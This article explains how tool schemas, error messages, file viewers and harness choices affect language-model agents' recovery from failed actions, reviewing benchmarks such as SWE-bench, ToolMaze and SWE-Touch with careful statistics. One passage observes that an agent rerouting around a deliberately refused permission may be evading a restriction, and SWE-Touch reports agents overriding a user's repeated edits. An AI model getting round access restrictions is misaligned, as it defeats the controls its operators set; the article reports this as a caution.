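# How tool and interface design affects whether language-model agents recover from errors

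## Agents, tool calls and the interface between them

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It issues an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. The model only produces text and cannot open a file or run a program, so a separate program, the harness, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results as text. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, as do agents that handle refunds or search the web.

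Actions often fail, for example because a file has moved, a date is in the wrong format, or the text the agent is trying to replace is not in the file. Whether the agent recovers depends partly on the model and partly on what its tools show, what they require the agent to write, what they check and what text they return. Developers can change the tools without retraining the model.

### The agent loop

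*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs the loop. The harness builds a prompt from instructions, a list of the available tools, a few facts about the machine (such as the current directory) and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments.

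Suppose a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The model calls a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt with a shared identifier that links them, and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message instead of a call, and one request can lead to hundreds of calls.

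Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin gives efficiency as the reason, since the provider can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged part. The copying also keeps a failed call and the message that followed it in the model's input at every later step.

Harnesses do depart from this rule, because a long task can fill the model's context window, the limit on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one query. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Other harnesses trim old results as the task proceeds. Whoever writes the harness therefore decides how much of an earlier failure the model can still read.

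The meaning of "harness" varies slightly between sources. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably for the system that processes inputs, manages tool calls and returns results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools the model works from, and "harness" for the layer that runs the model. More importantly, Anthropic notes that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. A poor score can come from either, and only an experiment that holds one of them fixed can separate their effects.

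### Tool schemas, tool results and the error flag

The model learns what tools it has from their schemas, each of which is a machine-readable description of one tool. Many harnesses now take these schemas from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to models. Under MCP's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments, their types and which are required. The specification's example, `get_weather`, has one required argument, `location`, a string holding a city name or zip code. Codex's `shell` tool has the same form, with a required command and an optional working directory and time limit.

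A tool call returns a tool result. In MCP, this is a block of content, usually text, together with an error flag, a field named `isError`. When a tool fails, it should set the flag to true and put an explanation in the text, as in the specification's example of a flight search: "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025."

MCP has a separate channel for protocol errors, which are faults in the request, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. The specification recommends that harnesses pass flagged tool results to the model. It makes passing on protocol errors optional because a model is less likely to be able to fix them. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers who write tools in TypeScript, goes further, describing a protocol error as a response that the model never sees.

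The channel that carries an error can determine whether the model is able to recover. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change note that the project has since adopted, works through the flight example. A schema can check a date's format but cannot require that the date be in the future, so a call with a past date passes the schema and the tool's own code has to reject it. Some servers reported that rejection as a protocol error. The harness intercepted it, so the reason for the failure never entered the model's prompt and the model could not act on it. According to the note, the code editor Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 and repeated the same request three times. The note offers this as an illustration and reports no experiment, so its claim that reporting these failures as tool execution errors would greatly raise completion rates is a prediction.

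The tool's code sets the flag, so it marks only failures that a programmer thought to detect. If an edit goes in the wrong place, the tool can still return a result with the flag set to false.

### The agent-computer interface

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) coined the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands an agent can use and the form in which it receives the computer's state. They also include what the harness keeps, shortens or drops from earlier steps.

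Yang and colleagues start from the tools that human programmers use. Programmers rarely write large systems in a bare command line; they use editors that colour the syntax, underline mistakes and jump between files. The paper proposes that language models are a new category of user with their own needs. A person can skim past irrelevant lines, but every line a model receives uses memory and computation, and distracting text can make its answers worse. The standard Linux shell also served their agents badly because it has no simple command for changing a small part of a file and gives no feedback after an invalid edit.

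The team built SWE-agent, a harness for software repair, by keeping the model fixed and changing the interface around it. They read through the agent's behaviour on development tasks, looked for the places where it got stuck, and ran a search over settings such as the number of lines to display. Four design principles came out of this work:

- Actions should be simple, with few options and short documentation. Many shell commands have dozens of options.
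- Actions should be compact, so that an important operation such as an edit takes one step instead of a chain of small commands over several turns.
- Feedback should be informative but concise. After an edit, for example, the agent should see the revised lines. When a command prints nothing, SWE-agent returns a sentence confirming that it ran successfully.
- Guardrails should limit the spread of errors and speed recovery. SWE-agent's edit command runs a linter, a program that inspects code for errors without running it, and discards an edit that introduces a serious one.

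Only the last principle mentions errors, but the others are also relevant to them. A command with few options gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong, and an agent that sees the revised lines can catch a mistake that no checker would flag. The designers drew the principles from one project, in which they tuned the interface for GPT-4 Turbo. In their experiments, they removed or replaced components such as the linter or the file viewer, but did not test each principle in isolation.

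### One failed edit, step by step

Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for a file-editing tool used with Claude models, gives an example in which an agent fixes a short Python file, `primes.py`, that is missing a colon on line 19. The fix succeeds on the first attempt, but a small slip by the agent could turn the same task into a typical failure.

The agent first calls the tool's `view` command, and the harness returns the file's text with a number before each line. Design affects what the agent sees at this step, because a harness can return the whole file or a range of lines, and can cut off a long file at a character limit. The line numbers help the agent find its place, but they are not part of the file, so the agent must leave them out when it quotes a line.

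Next the agent has to express the change using the tool's `str_replace` command, which takes the old text and the new text. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. The agent has the right repair in mind but writes eight spaces before the word `for` where the file has four. This mistake is possible only because the command requires the agent to quote the old text. SWE-agent's original `edit` command takes the first and last line numbers instead, so the agent can't misquote the old text but may replace the wrong lines.

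The harness now checks the request. Anthropic's sample code counts how often the old text occurs in the file and makes the replacement only if the count is exactly one. Here the count is zero, so the file stays unchanged. This check is easy to leave out because Python's built-in replace function raises no error when it finds no match and simply returns the original text. A harness without the check could then report success and leave the agent with a false belief about the file. A harness could also check the syntax after a successful replacement, and the documentation includes sample code for that.

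Finally, the agent gets back a text message. When the quotation isn't found in the file, the documentation recommends this message, with the error flag set to true: "Error: No match found for replacement. Please check your text and try again." This identifies the quotation as the reason the edit failed but not which character was wrong, because the message includes neither the closest line in the file nor how the quotation differs from it. The recommended message for a quotation that occurs several times is more specific, with the number of matches and a request for more surrounding context.

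The harness appends this result and queries the model again. The prompt now holds the user's request, the numbered file, the faulty call and the error. That is enough for the agent to recover here, because it can compare its quotation with line 19, or view the file again, and send a corrected call. It can also repeat the same call, which will fail again because neither the file nor the quotation has changed.

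### SWE-bench and its standing in 2026

Much of the evidence on interface design comes from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the unrepaired code, and succeeds only if its change passes tests it cannot see. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes that is cheaper to run. It excludes any issue whose reference solution edits more than one file. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that software engineers screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

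The usual measure is the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose hidden tests all pass. On Lite, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model for both agents, Yang and colleagues measured 18.0% for SWE-agent and 7.3% for an agent that had only the Linux shell. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 percentage points somewhat overstates the interface's effect, because SWE-agent's prompt included a worked demonstration and the shell agent's did not. The gain was 7 points when both agents had a demonstration (18.0% against 11.0%) and 9 points when neither did (16.3% against 7.3%).

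The benchmark has since become much less trusted as a measure of the strongest models. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified subset, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or details of the task text from memory for some tasks, which means that this material was in their training data. The second is faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions. The percentage does not apply to the whole set, because the audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, but the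 flawed problems still make up about 82 of the 500 tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of Verified, then withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are also broken. Others still use Verified, and SWE-bench's own site still lists results on it, by default showing those with every model run in the same simple harness.

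These faults distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between interfaces. When one model attempts the same tasks through two interfaces, a fix it has memorised will probably succeed through either, and a test that rejects correct answers will reject them from both. The faults will therefore most likely make a real difference between the interfaces look smaller. Chance is a bigger problem in small comparisons. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on Lite and found that the average score varied little, but the outcome on individual tasks could change considerably. On 300 tasks, a difference of 3 percentage points is nine tasks.

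## What counts as noticing an error and recovering from it

Studies of error recovery measure several different things. There are four separate questions: did an action fail, did the agent receive any sign of the failure, was its next action right, and did it finish the task? In the `primes.py` example, the edit failed, the error message was the sign, and a corrected quotation was the right next action. If the agent had missed a second bug in the file, it would have recovered from the failed edit but still failed the task. Agents also sometimes finish a task without noticing an error, for example by overlooking a failed search and guessing the file's location correctly.

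Noticing an error is harder to measure than recovering from it, because researchers can infer noticing only from what the agent writes or does. An agent can also notice a failure and still act wrongly. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recognised a date-conversion tool had returned corrupted data but called the next tool anyway.

How much the agent has to notice for itself depends on the kind of failure. A clean failure changes nothing and produces a message that the action was refused or had no effect, so the agent can try again from the same state. A silent failure has a wrong effect but raises no error, as when an edit changes the wrong function. The agent must discover the failure without a message, and may already have built further work on it.

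### The right next action

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors into four kinds according to what the agent should do next.

| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The service is briefly unavailable, or the agent has hit a rate limit | Repeat the same call, if repeating is safe |
| Fixable | "old_string must not be empty" | Call again with the corrected value |
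| Unrecoverable | The service requires an access token that the agent lacks | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing, or a command ends with an error code | Depends on the context: another path, another command or a report |

Stopping to report an error can be a correct recovery. If an agent lacks an access token, repeating the call is futile, but a clear report lets the user supply the token. A measure that counts only finished tasks gives an agent that stops and reports this error a zero, the same score as an agent that abandons a solvable problem.

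The error message alone does not always show whether an error is recoverable. Woo and colleagues treat a refused permission as unrecoverable. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark offers several tools for the same job, so they count "Access Forbidden" as a fault in one tool and expect the agent to switch to an equivalent one if there is one. That is reasonable in a simulation that openly offers the substitute. In a company's systems, however, somebody may have refused the permission on purpose, and an agent that finds another route to the same data may be evading a restriction.

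A timeout is a useful test of these definitions. Suppose an agent calls a tool that books a flight, and the harness reports that no reply arrived within 30 seconds. The agent doesn't know whether the request never reached the airline or the airline booked the seat and the confirmation got lost. The failure is not silent, because there is an error message, but it is not clean either, because the booking may exist.

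Woo and colleagues limit their rule for transient errors by noting that a timeout does not show that an operation with side effects failed. The same error text can therefore call for a retry in one case and a check in another. An agent that was looking up the weather can repeat the call. An agent that was booking a flight should first look at the list of bookings, since a second call could buy a second ticket. If no tool can show the bookings, the agent should tell the user that it does not know whether the booking went through.

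### What SWE-agent's edit figures show

SWE-agent's 2024 results show how difficult a recovery rate is to interpret. Yang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 Turbo on all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, and the linter rejected at least one edit in 1,185 runs (51.7%). They counted a recovery when a series of consecutive rejected edits ended in a successful one. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2% after one rejection.

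These two figures imply how often the first try succeeded. Call that share *p*. Every edit that eventually succeeds does so either at once or after at least one failure, so:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.572 = 0.905

*p* = (0.905 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.78

Out of 100 edits, about 78 succeeded on the first try and 22 failed. Of those 22, about 13 succeeded later and 9 never did.

The drop from 90.5% to 57.2% does not prove that a failed edit makes the next attempt worse. Harder edits fail more often, so edits that have failed once are harder on average than the rest. Suppose that 70 of 100 edits are easy and succeed on 90% of tries, that the other 30 are hard and succeed on 50%, and that a failure changes neither rate. On the first try, 63 easy edits and 15 hard ones succeed, for a total of 78%, the same as SWE-agent's rate. Of the 22 that fail, 15 are hard. About 14 of the 22 succeed on the second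 try, or 63%, which is 15 points lower than on the first try only because a larger share of the edits are hard.

Failures may also do harm, for instance if the model copies its rejected attempt from the prompt. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep the failed action the same and vary only what the agent sees afterwards. Woo and colleagues do this by varying how the error reaches the model.

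The same problem affects comparisons between interfaces. If an edit command prevents most careless slips, the errors that remain come mainly from hard edits. The agent could then recover from a smaller share of its errors than it would with a worse command, even though it makes fewer errors and resolves more tasks.

In SWE-agent's figures, an edit also counts as successful once the linter accepts it, even if it replaces the wrong lines with valid code. A successful edit may also fail to fix the problem. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 unresolved runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause of failure. It assigned 23.4% to a cascade of failed edits and 52.0% to repairs that were incorrect or too narrow. These shares are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own on 87% of a sample they labelled by hand.

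### Benchmarks that inject failures

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by injecting the same fault at the same point for every model. Differences in recovery then no longer depend on which calls each model happens to get wrong.

*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) takes a correct sequence of tool calls, cuts it off at a random step and places an error there. Some errors are the agent's own, such as a wrong tool or a wrong argument. For these, the benchmark scores whether the model detects the error, names its category and corrects the call. Other errors come from the environment, such as a lost connection. For these, the model should retry a limited number of times. If the problem persists, it should either skip the step and do what remains possible, or finish and ask the user for guidance.

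Separate scores can reveal a weakness that an average would hide. GPT-4o had the best overall result, 69%, and scored 86% on choosing the right tool for a corrected call, but it scored only 21% on retrying after an environment error, against 63% for Llama 3.1 70B. The models in this comparison are now about two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is also limited because the model responds to errors in a sequence that somebody else prepared, which may differ from dealing with its own mistakes.

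Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze, which runs an agent through whole tasks with 270 simulated tools for uses such as travel, finance and office work. It has 400 basic tasks, each with one fault-free version and four versions with faults. A fault is either explicit (the tool returns an error) or implicit (the tool returns well-formed but wrong data), and either transient (affecting only the first call) or permanent. The table gives the average recovery rates of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when the prompt warned them about tool failures.

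| Fault | What the tool returns | Right response | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | An error such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", once | Repeat the call | 81% |
| Explicit, permanent | An error such as "Tool Permanently Removed", every time | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| Implicit, transient | Wrong data, once | Repeat the call | 28% |
| Implicit, permanent | Wrong data, every time | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 18% |

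In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues set the text of each fault in advance, so every model receives the same one. Where several tools can do the same job, they attach the fault to whichever one the agent calls first, so that no agent avoids it by luck. They measure recovery separately from task success, using only runs in which the agent met the fault. They count a retry or a change of route as recovery, as well as a decision to stop where no route exists.

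An explicit fault in ToolMaze is close to a clean failure. The harness returns the prepared error instead of running the tool, so a booking that times out never took effect and the agent can safely repeat it. An implicit fault resembles a silent failure, except that the tool returns wrong data rather than making an unwanted change to the computer. (Loud/Quiet, another benchmark, similarly separates visible failures from silent corruption.) ToolMaze uses wrong data that common sense can detect, such as a negative price, or Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing. Recovery would probably be worse than 28% and 18% if the errors looked plausible.

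The models did especially badly when they should have stopped. In the simplest tasks, which have a single chain of tools and no substitutes, the agent succeeds against a permanent explicit fault only by stopping. With a standard prompt, the nine models stopped in 1% to 9% of tasks. Part of this result comes from the instructions, since the standard prompt requires the agent to complete every sub-task and includes nothing about stopping. The prompt with the warning adds that the agent should stop and report when no tool can perform a required step. With that prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stopped in 60% of tasks, up from 9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped in only 21%, up from 6%.

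CRITICTOOL and ToolMaze also use different standards for what an agent should do at this point. CRITICTOOL accepts an agent that skips the broken step and completes the sub-tasks that are still possible. ToolMaze lowers an agent's score for calling later tools in the chain after a permanent failure. Both policies make sense for some users, so an agent can notice the failure and still score low because it followed a different policy from the benchmark's.

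The warning also helped with implicit faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 7% of the tasks with an implicit transient fault under the standard prompt and 43% under the prompt with the warning. A few sentences of instruction therefore got the model to do a lot of checking that it could do but usually didn't.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a flaw in ToolMaze's own harness that could affect its scores. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation. This was a silent failure of the harness, and it left calls that had never run in the next step's prompt. The paper corrected the flaw for its own experiments and reran the affected tasks. It is unclear how much the flaw changed the original results, but it would have most hurt the scores of models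 that often write several calls at once.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) shows the gap between finishing a task and recovering well most clearly. Its benchmark has 10,626 cases in which an agent runs several tools in parallel and meets errors of 14 types, such as a missing argument, a timeout or a wrong assumption about which step depends on which. The agent receives a partly completed plan and the latest tool results, and must explain what went wrong and write a new plan. The benchmark checks whether the new plan completes the task within a set number of steps. It also applies fifteen other criteria, which cover the plan's structure, the diagnosis and the quality of the replanning. A language model judges most of these, and its marks matched those of human annotators about 81% of the time.

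All 17 model configurations completed between about 89% and 95% of the tasks, but none averaged 70 out of 100 on the criteria. On cases with a recent error, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 94.8% and GPT-4o mini 89.3%. Their average marks were 69.2 and 42.0. Opus 4.6 scored higher on diagnosis (78.9) than on replanning (55.2), where Guan and colleagues deduct marks for unnecessary changes and extra rounds. For the two models they examined by error type, redundant calls were the hardest to diagnose. A redundant call produces no error message and often no visible harm, so the agent has little to react to.

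In applications where a few extra lookups cost almost nothing, the completion rate near 95% is more relevant than these low marks. But the wasted calls are a fault in themselves if each call costs money or changes a record.

### Sampling error and run-to-run variation

Most evidence about single parts of an interface comes from ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and compare scores. The differences are often small. With its linter, SWE-agent resolved 54 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (18.0%); without it, 45 (15.0%). If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

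√(0.18 × 0.82 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.03

The standard error is about 3 percentage points, as large as the difference, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +9 points. The linter may well have helped, but the two totals are also compatible with no effect.

The runs were not really independent, because both used the same 300 tasks. A paired test takes advantage of this by looking only at the tasks where the two versions' outcomes differ. Suppose the linter version solved nine tasks that the other failed, and the other version solved none that the linter version failed. If the linter made no difference, a split of nine to zero would arise by chance about once in 250 comparisons. Now suppose that the linter version solved 30 tasks that the other failed, and the other solved 21 that the linter version failed. The totals would still be 54 and 45, but a split at least that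 uneven would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The totals alone cannot distinguish these cases, so an ablation is much more informative when it includes the result for each task.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests four models on the same 80 ToolMaze tasks. Each model attempts every task with and without the paper's change to the interface, in random order, and the main test compares the paired outcomes. The combined analysis groups results by task, so that it doesn't treat the 320 paired comparisons as independent when they come from only 80 tasks.

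Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard tasks but not the chance variation between runs of the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another, although the software began in the same state each time.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They tested 12 combinations of three open models, two harnesses and two temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Across the combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

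Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output exactly repeatable, did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small numerical differences. In one example, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens and then slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second resolved the issue.

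These differences also limit how much we can learn about an agent's ability from one run. One combination of model and harness resolved 34.4% of tasks on average. It would resolve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For many tasks, then, whether the agent gets past its errors depends partly on chance.

Yang and colleagues' six runs of SWE-agent on Lite varied less, averaging 17.94% with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. If that standard deviation is accurate, a 3-point advantage for the linter would usually reappear in a rerun on the same 300 tasks, though it might not appear on other tasks. But six runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and Bjarnason and colleagues, using a larger set of tasks, found larger values in every combination they tried.

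They also calculated how many runs each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, each version needs two runs to detect a 5-point difference, nine for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. The same formula gives four runs for 3 points, the size of the linter's apparent effect.

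## File viewers and search results

An agent's only information about a file is the text its tools have returned. If that text leaves out a relevant line, the agent may write an edit that conflicts with that line. If the text is out of date, the agent may try to change code that no longer exists. The agent can also use this text to notice its mistakes.

Yang and colleagues consider the standard Linux shell poorly suited to viewing files. The `cat` command prints a whole file and can fill the context window with irrelevant code. The `sed` command can print a range of lines, but it doesn't track the agent's position, so the agent must work out new start and end lines each time it reads further.

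### SWE-agent's viewer, search and history

SWE-agent's viewer stores a position in an open file and shows at most 100 lines around it. The agent moves this window with `scroll_down` and `scroll_up`, or jumps to a line with `goto`. Above the code, the viewer shows the file's path and total number of lines. It also numbers each line and shows how many lines are above and below the window, so the agent can tell that it is looking at part of a file. After each successful edit, the viewer shows the new text around the change, so an agent that has replaced one line too many can see the mistake in the next message.

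A window can also hide the cause of an error. In one run, the agent's edit dropped a parameter from the first lines of a long function. Code further down still used that parameter, but the function was too long to fit in the window.

When the agent searches a directory, SWE-agent lists the matching files and the number of matches in each. If a search has more than 50 results, the tool shows none of them and prompts the agent to use a more specific query. The harness also shortens the history by reducing all but the last five observations (the outputs of the agent's commands) to a single line each. It keeps the agent's reasoning and commands.

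Yang and colleagues tested these choices with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, changing one choice at a time. The default version resolved 18.0% of the tasks. The intervals in the table use the same approximation as the linter calculation above.

| Change from the default | Resolved | Default's advantage, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-line window | 14.3% | 3.7 | −2.2 to 9.6 |
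| Whole file shown | 12.7% | 5.3 | −0.4 to 11.1 |
| Search results one by one | 12.0% | 6.0 | 0.3 to 11.7 |
| No search tool | 15.7% | 2.3 | −3.7 to 8.3 |
| Full history kept | 15.0% | 3.0 | −2.9 to 8.9 |

By this standard, only the gap for one-by-one search exceeds sampling error, though the gap for the whole file comes close. The search result is only modest evidence, because one of five comparisons can meet the standard by chance. Like the linter's apparent effect, the gaps would probably reappear in a rerun on the same 300 tasks but might not appear on other tasks.

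The one-by-one tool copied the search function of text editors made for people, showing each match with its surrounding lines and offering `next` and `prev` commands. A person glances at a few matches and stops, but the agents tended to call `next` until they had inspected every match, which could use up their budget or context window. Yang and colleagues conclude that this tool was worse than having no search tool, but the 3.7-point gap between the two is within sampling error.

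They argue that showing a whole file in the viewer distracts the model with irrelevant code. They say less about why a 30-line window was too small, but they observe that agents scroll repeatedly when a function does not fit in the window. They also argue that shortening old observations in the history leaves room for more steps and removes outdated copies of files.

Each run had a budget of $4, and longer observations make every later query more expensive, so an agent that read whole files could fail because the text distracted it or because it ran out of money sooner. Yang and colleagues doubted that raising the budget would help much, since successful runs tended to finish early, but they didn't repeat the window test with a higher budget.

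The best window size may also depend on the model. On 37 development tasks, the team compared windows of 100 and 200 lines under four combinations of other settings. GPT-4 Turbo did better with 100 lines in all four, while Claude 3 Opus did better with 100 in two and with 200 in the other two.

### Long files and long outputs in current agents

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the window-size comparison with a current long-context model, and no controlled study appears to compare ways to page through a file or cut a long output. The finding that showing 100 lines at a time works better than showing the whole file therefore rests on one model, a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and may not hold for current models.

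Many current tools let the model choose how much of a file to view. Anthropic's `view` command returns either the whole file or a requested range of lines. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a viewer that has the same option and marks any output it has cut short.

Truncated output is rare for any one command but common over a whole run. *TurnCost* (2026) found truncation markers in 518 of 56,164 observations (0.9%), but these came from 367 of 600 runs. SWE-agent now cuts an observation at 100,000 characters by default, but a typical one is a few hundred tokens long. *TurnCost* attributes the short outputs to tools that return a region of a file or a list of matches instead of everything.

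Recovery can depend on whether the agent can retrieve text the harness has removed, such as the one useful line in the middle of a test log. *TurnCost* recommends that a harness notify the agent when it removes something and provide a way to get it back. The harness in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) does both. It saves the full output of every shell command to a file. When the output is too long, it shows the beginning and end, with a notice giving the full size and the file's location. The agent can then search the file without running the command again.

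*Context Has a Price* (2026) tested shortening the history by hiding all but the latest ten observations, using the open models Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash. In one comparison on 115 tasks, this cut the number of runs that hit the context limit from 21 to between 4 and 6. The resolve rate rose by 3.5 percentage points, or by 7.8 with a variant that times the hiding to save money. These gains amount to four and nine tasks, with one run per task, so they are weak evidence of a higher resolve rate. The fall in context-limit failures is clearer and supports the argument that a shorter history leaves room for more steps.

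### Files that change after the agent has read them

A user, another agent or an automatic formatter can edit a file after the agent has read it. The earlier text stays in the prompt and still looks valid. Search results can go out of date in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a search index that returns a function's old parameters because it was built before somebody edited the function. Repeating the search won't help until the index is rebuilt, but the agent can search the files directly instead.

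Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, isolated the effect of an outdated view. Each of their 40 tasks asked a question whose answer was in a folder of documents. The researchers altered a fact that the answer depended on, waited for the agent to read it, and then restored the original text. An agent that relied on what it had read was likely to answer wrongly. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly under four treatments.

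| What the harness did after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Added an alert that the file had been modified | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Required the agent to view the exact changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Updated or removed the old text in the prompt | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Even strong current models often failed to act on the alert, which named the file but left the agent to reread it. Showing the changes worked much better but used the most tokens, about twice as many as correcting the prompt. The agents in this experiment had no shell and could not run tests, which in ordinary programming might have exposed the outdated fact. The perfect scores come from a small benchmark that the team built around the problem its own method solves.

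These results conflict with a common way of saving money. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes an instruction that agents should reread text only after an edit, an external change or a truncation. This is sensible if the harness reports external changes. If it does not, the agent cannot tell when an external change has made rereading necessary.

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, studied a harder version of the problem, in which a simulated user makes a wrong change to the code during a repair. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they ran three models to find the code that a repair was likely to involve. A separate agent then wrote a small, plausible edit to that code, seven lines long on average. Tan and colleagues checked that the edit did not fix the bug and that the tests still failed when they combined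 the edit with the reference solution. For 4% of tasks, they found no suitable edit and used only messages.

The harness applied the edit when the agent read or changed the relevant code, up to three times per run. Each time, the simulated user sent a message defending the edit. The first message was friendly, and in the third, the user told the agent to stop reverting their work. The agents worked only through a shell, with no viewer to show them the file's current contents.

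The mean resolve rate of the nine models fell by 7.7 points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7, which ranked third when working alone, fell to eighth. Interruption alone does not explain the losses, because the average for seven of the models changed by only 0.1 points when the user's edit was a correct step towards the solution.

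Tan and colleagues examined the 526 runs that failed with the user's edit on tasks the same model had solved without it. They describe failures at three stages:

- The agent kept the conflicting code. This happened in 63.3% of these runs, according to labels assigned by GPT 5.5.
- The agent challenged the edit but did not complete the repair. In 13.9% of the runs it wrote a wrong replacement, and in 11.6% it fixed only part of the affected behaviour.
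- The agent removed the edit but then relied on a test that did not exercise the affected behaviour.

The strongest models failed differently from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the user's code in only 17.2% of its failures and wrote a wrong replacement in 37.9%. It often used the version-control tool git to restore the earlier file, then wrote its own version of the code.

The 7.7-point loss includes more than the effect of an outdated view. Some agents may never have noticed the change, while others saw it and deferred to a user who insisted on it. The benchmark counts both as failures, although obeying a user's direct instruction about their own code is not obviously a mistake. To separate the two causes, Tan and colleagues also tested four models with the same edit but without any messages, and the models' scores fell by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Adding the messages made the loss smaller for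 one model and slightly larger for three. The messages argued for the change as well as announcing it, so this result does not show that neutral notices are useless. Each comparison used a single run, and most of the differences are only a few tasks.

### The read-before-edit rule

To guard against outdated views, some coding agents have edit tools that reject changes to a file the agent has not read, or that has changed since the agent read it. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework for building agents that includes a simple version of this check. The edit tool records which files the agent has read in the conversation. If the agent tries to edit any other file, the tool returns the error "File Not Read", with instructions to read the file and copy the exact text to be changed. The tool also stores a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, and returns the error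 "File Modified Since Read" if the hash no longer matches. Claude Code instead compares the file's modification time with the time of the last read, according to the blogger finisky in *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*.

The rule replaces a possible silent failure with an error that leaves the file unchanged and gives the cause and the remedy. It is most useful when an agent overwrites a whole file, which would otherwise erase a user's recent changes without any error. It adds less to commands such as `str_replace`, which already fail if the quoted lines have changed, but it can still catch a relevant change elsewhere in the file, such as a renamed variable.

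A harness can record a file as read even when the agent has not seen the relevant part. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore allows an edit only after the agent has read the whole file. If the file is long, the agent must load all the text that SWE-agent's viewer was designed to keep out of the agent's context.

A record that an agent has read a file doesn't show that the text is still in the prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that replaces the result of a file read with a short note giving its line and character counts. If an edit tool checks only that a read took place, it will accept an edit from an agent that can no longer see the file.

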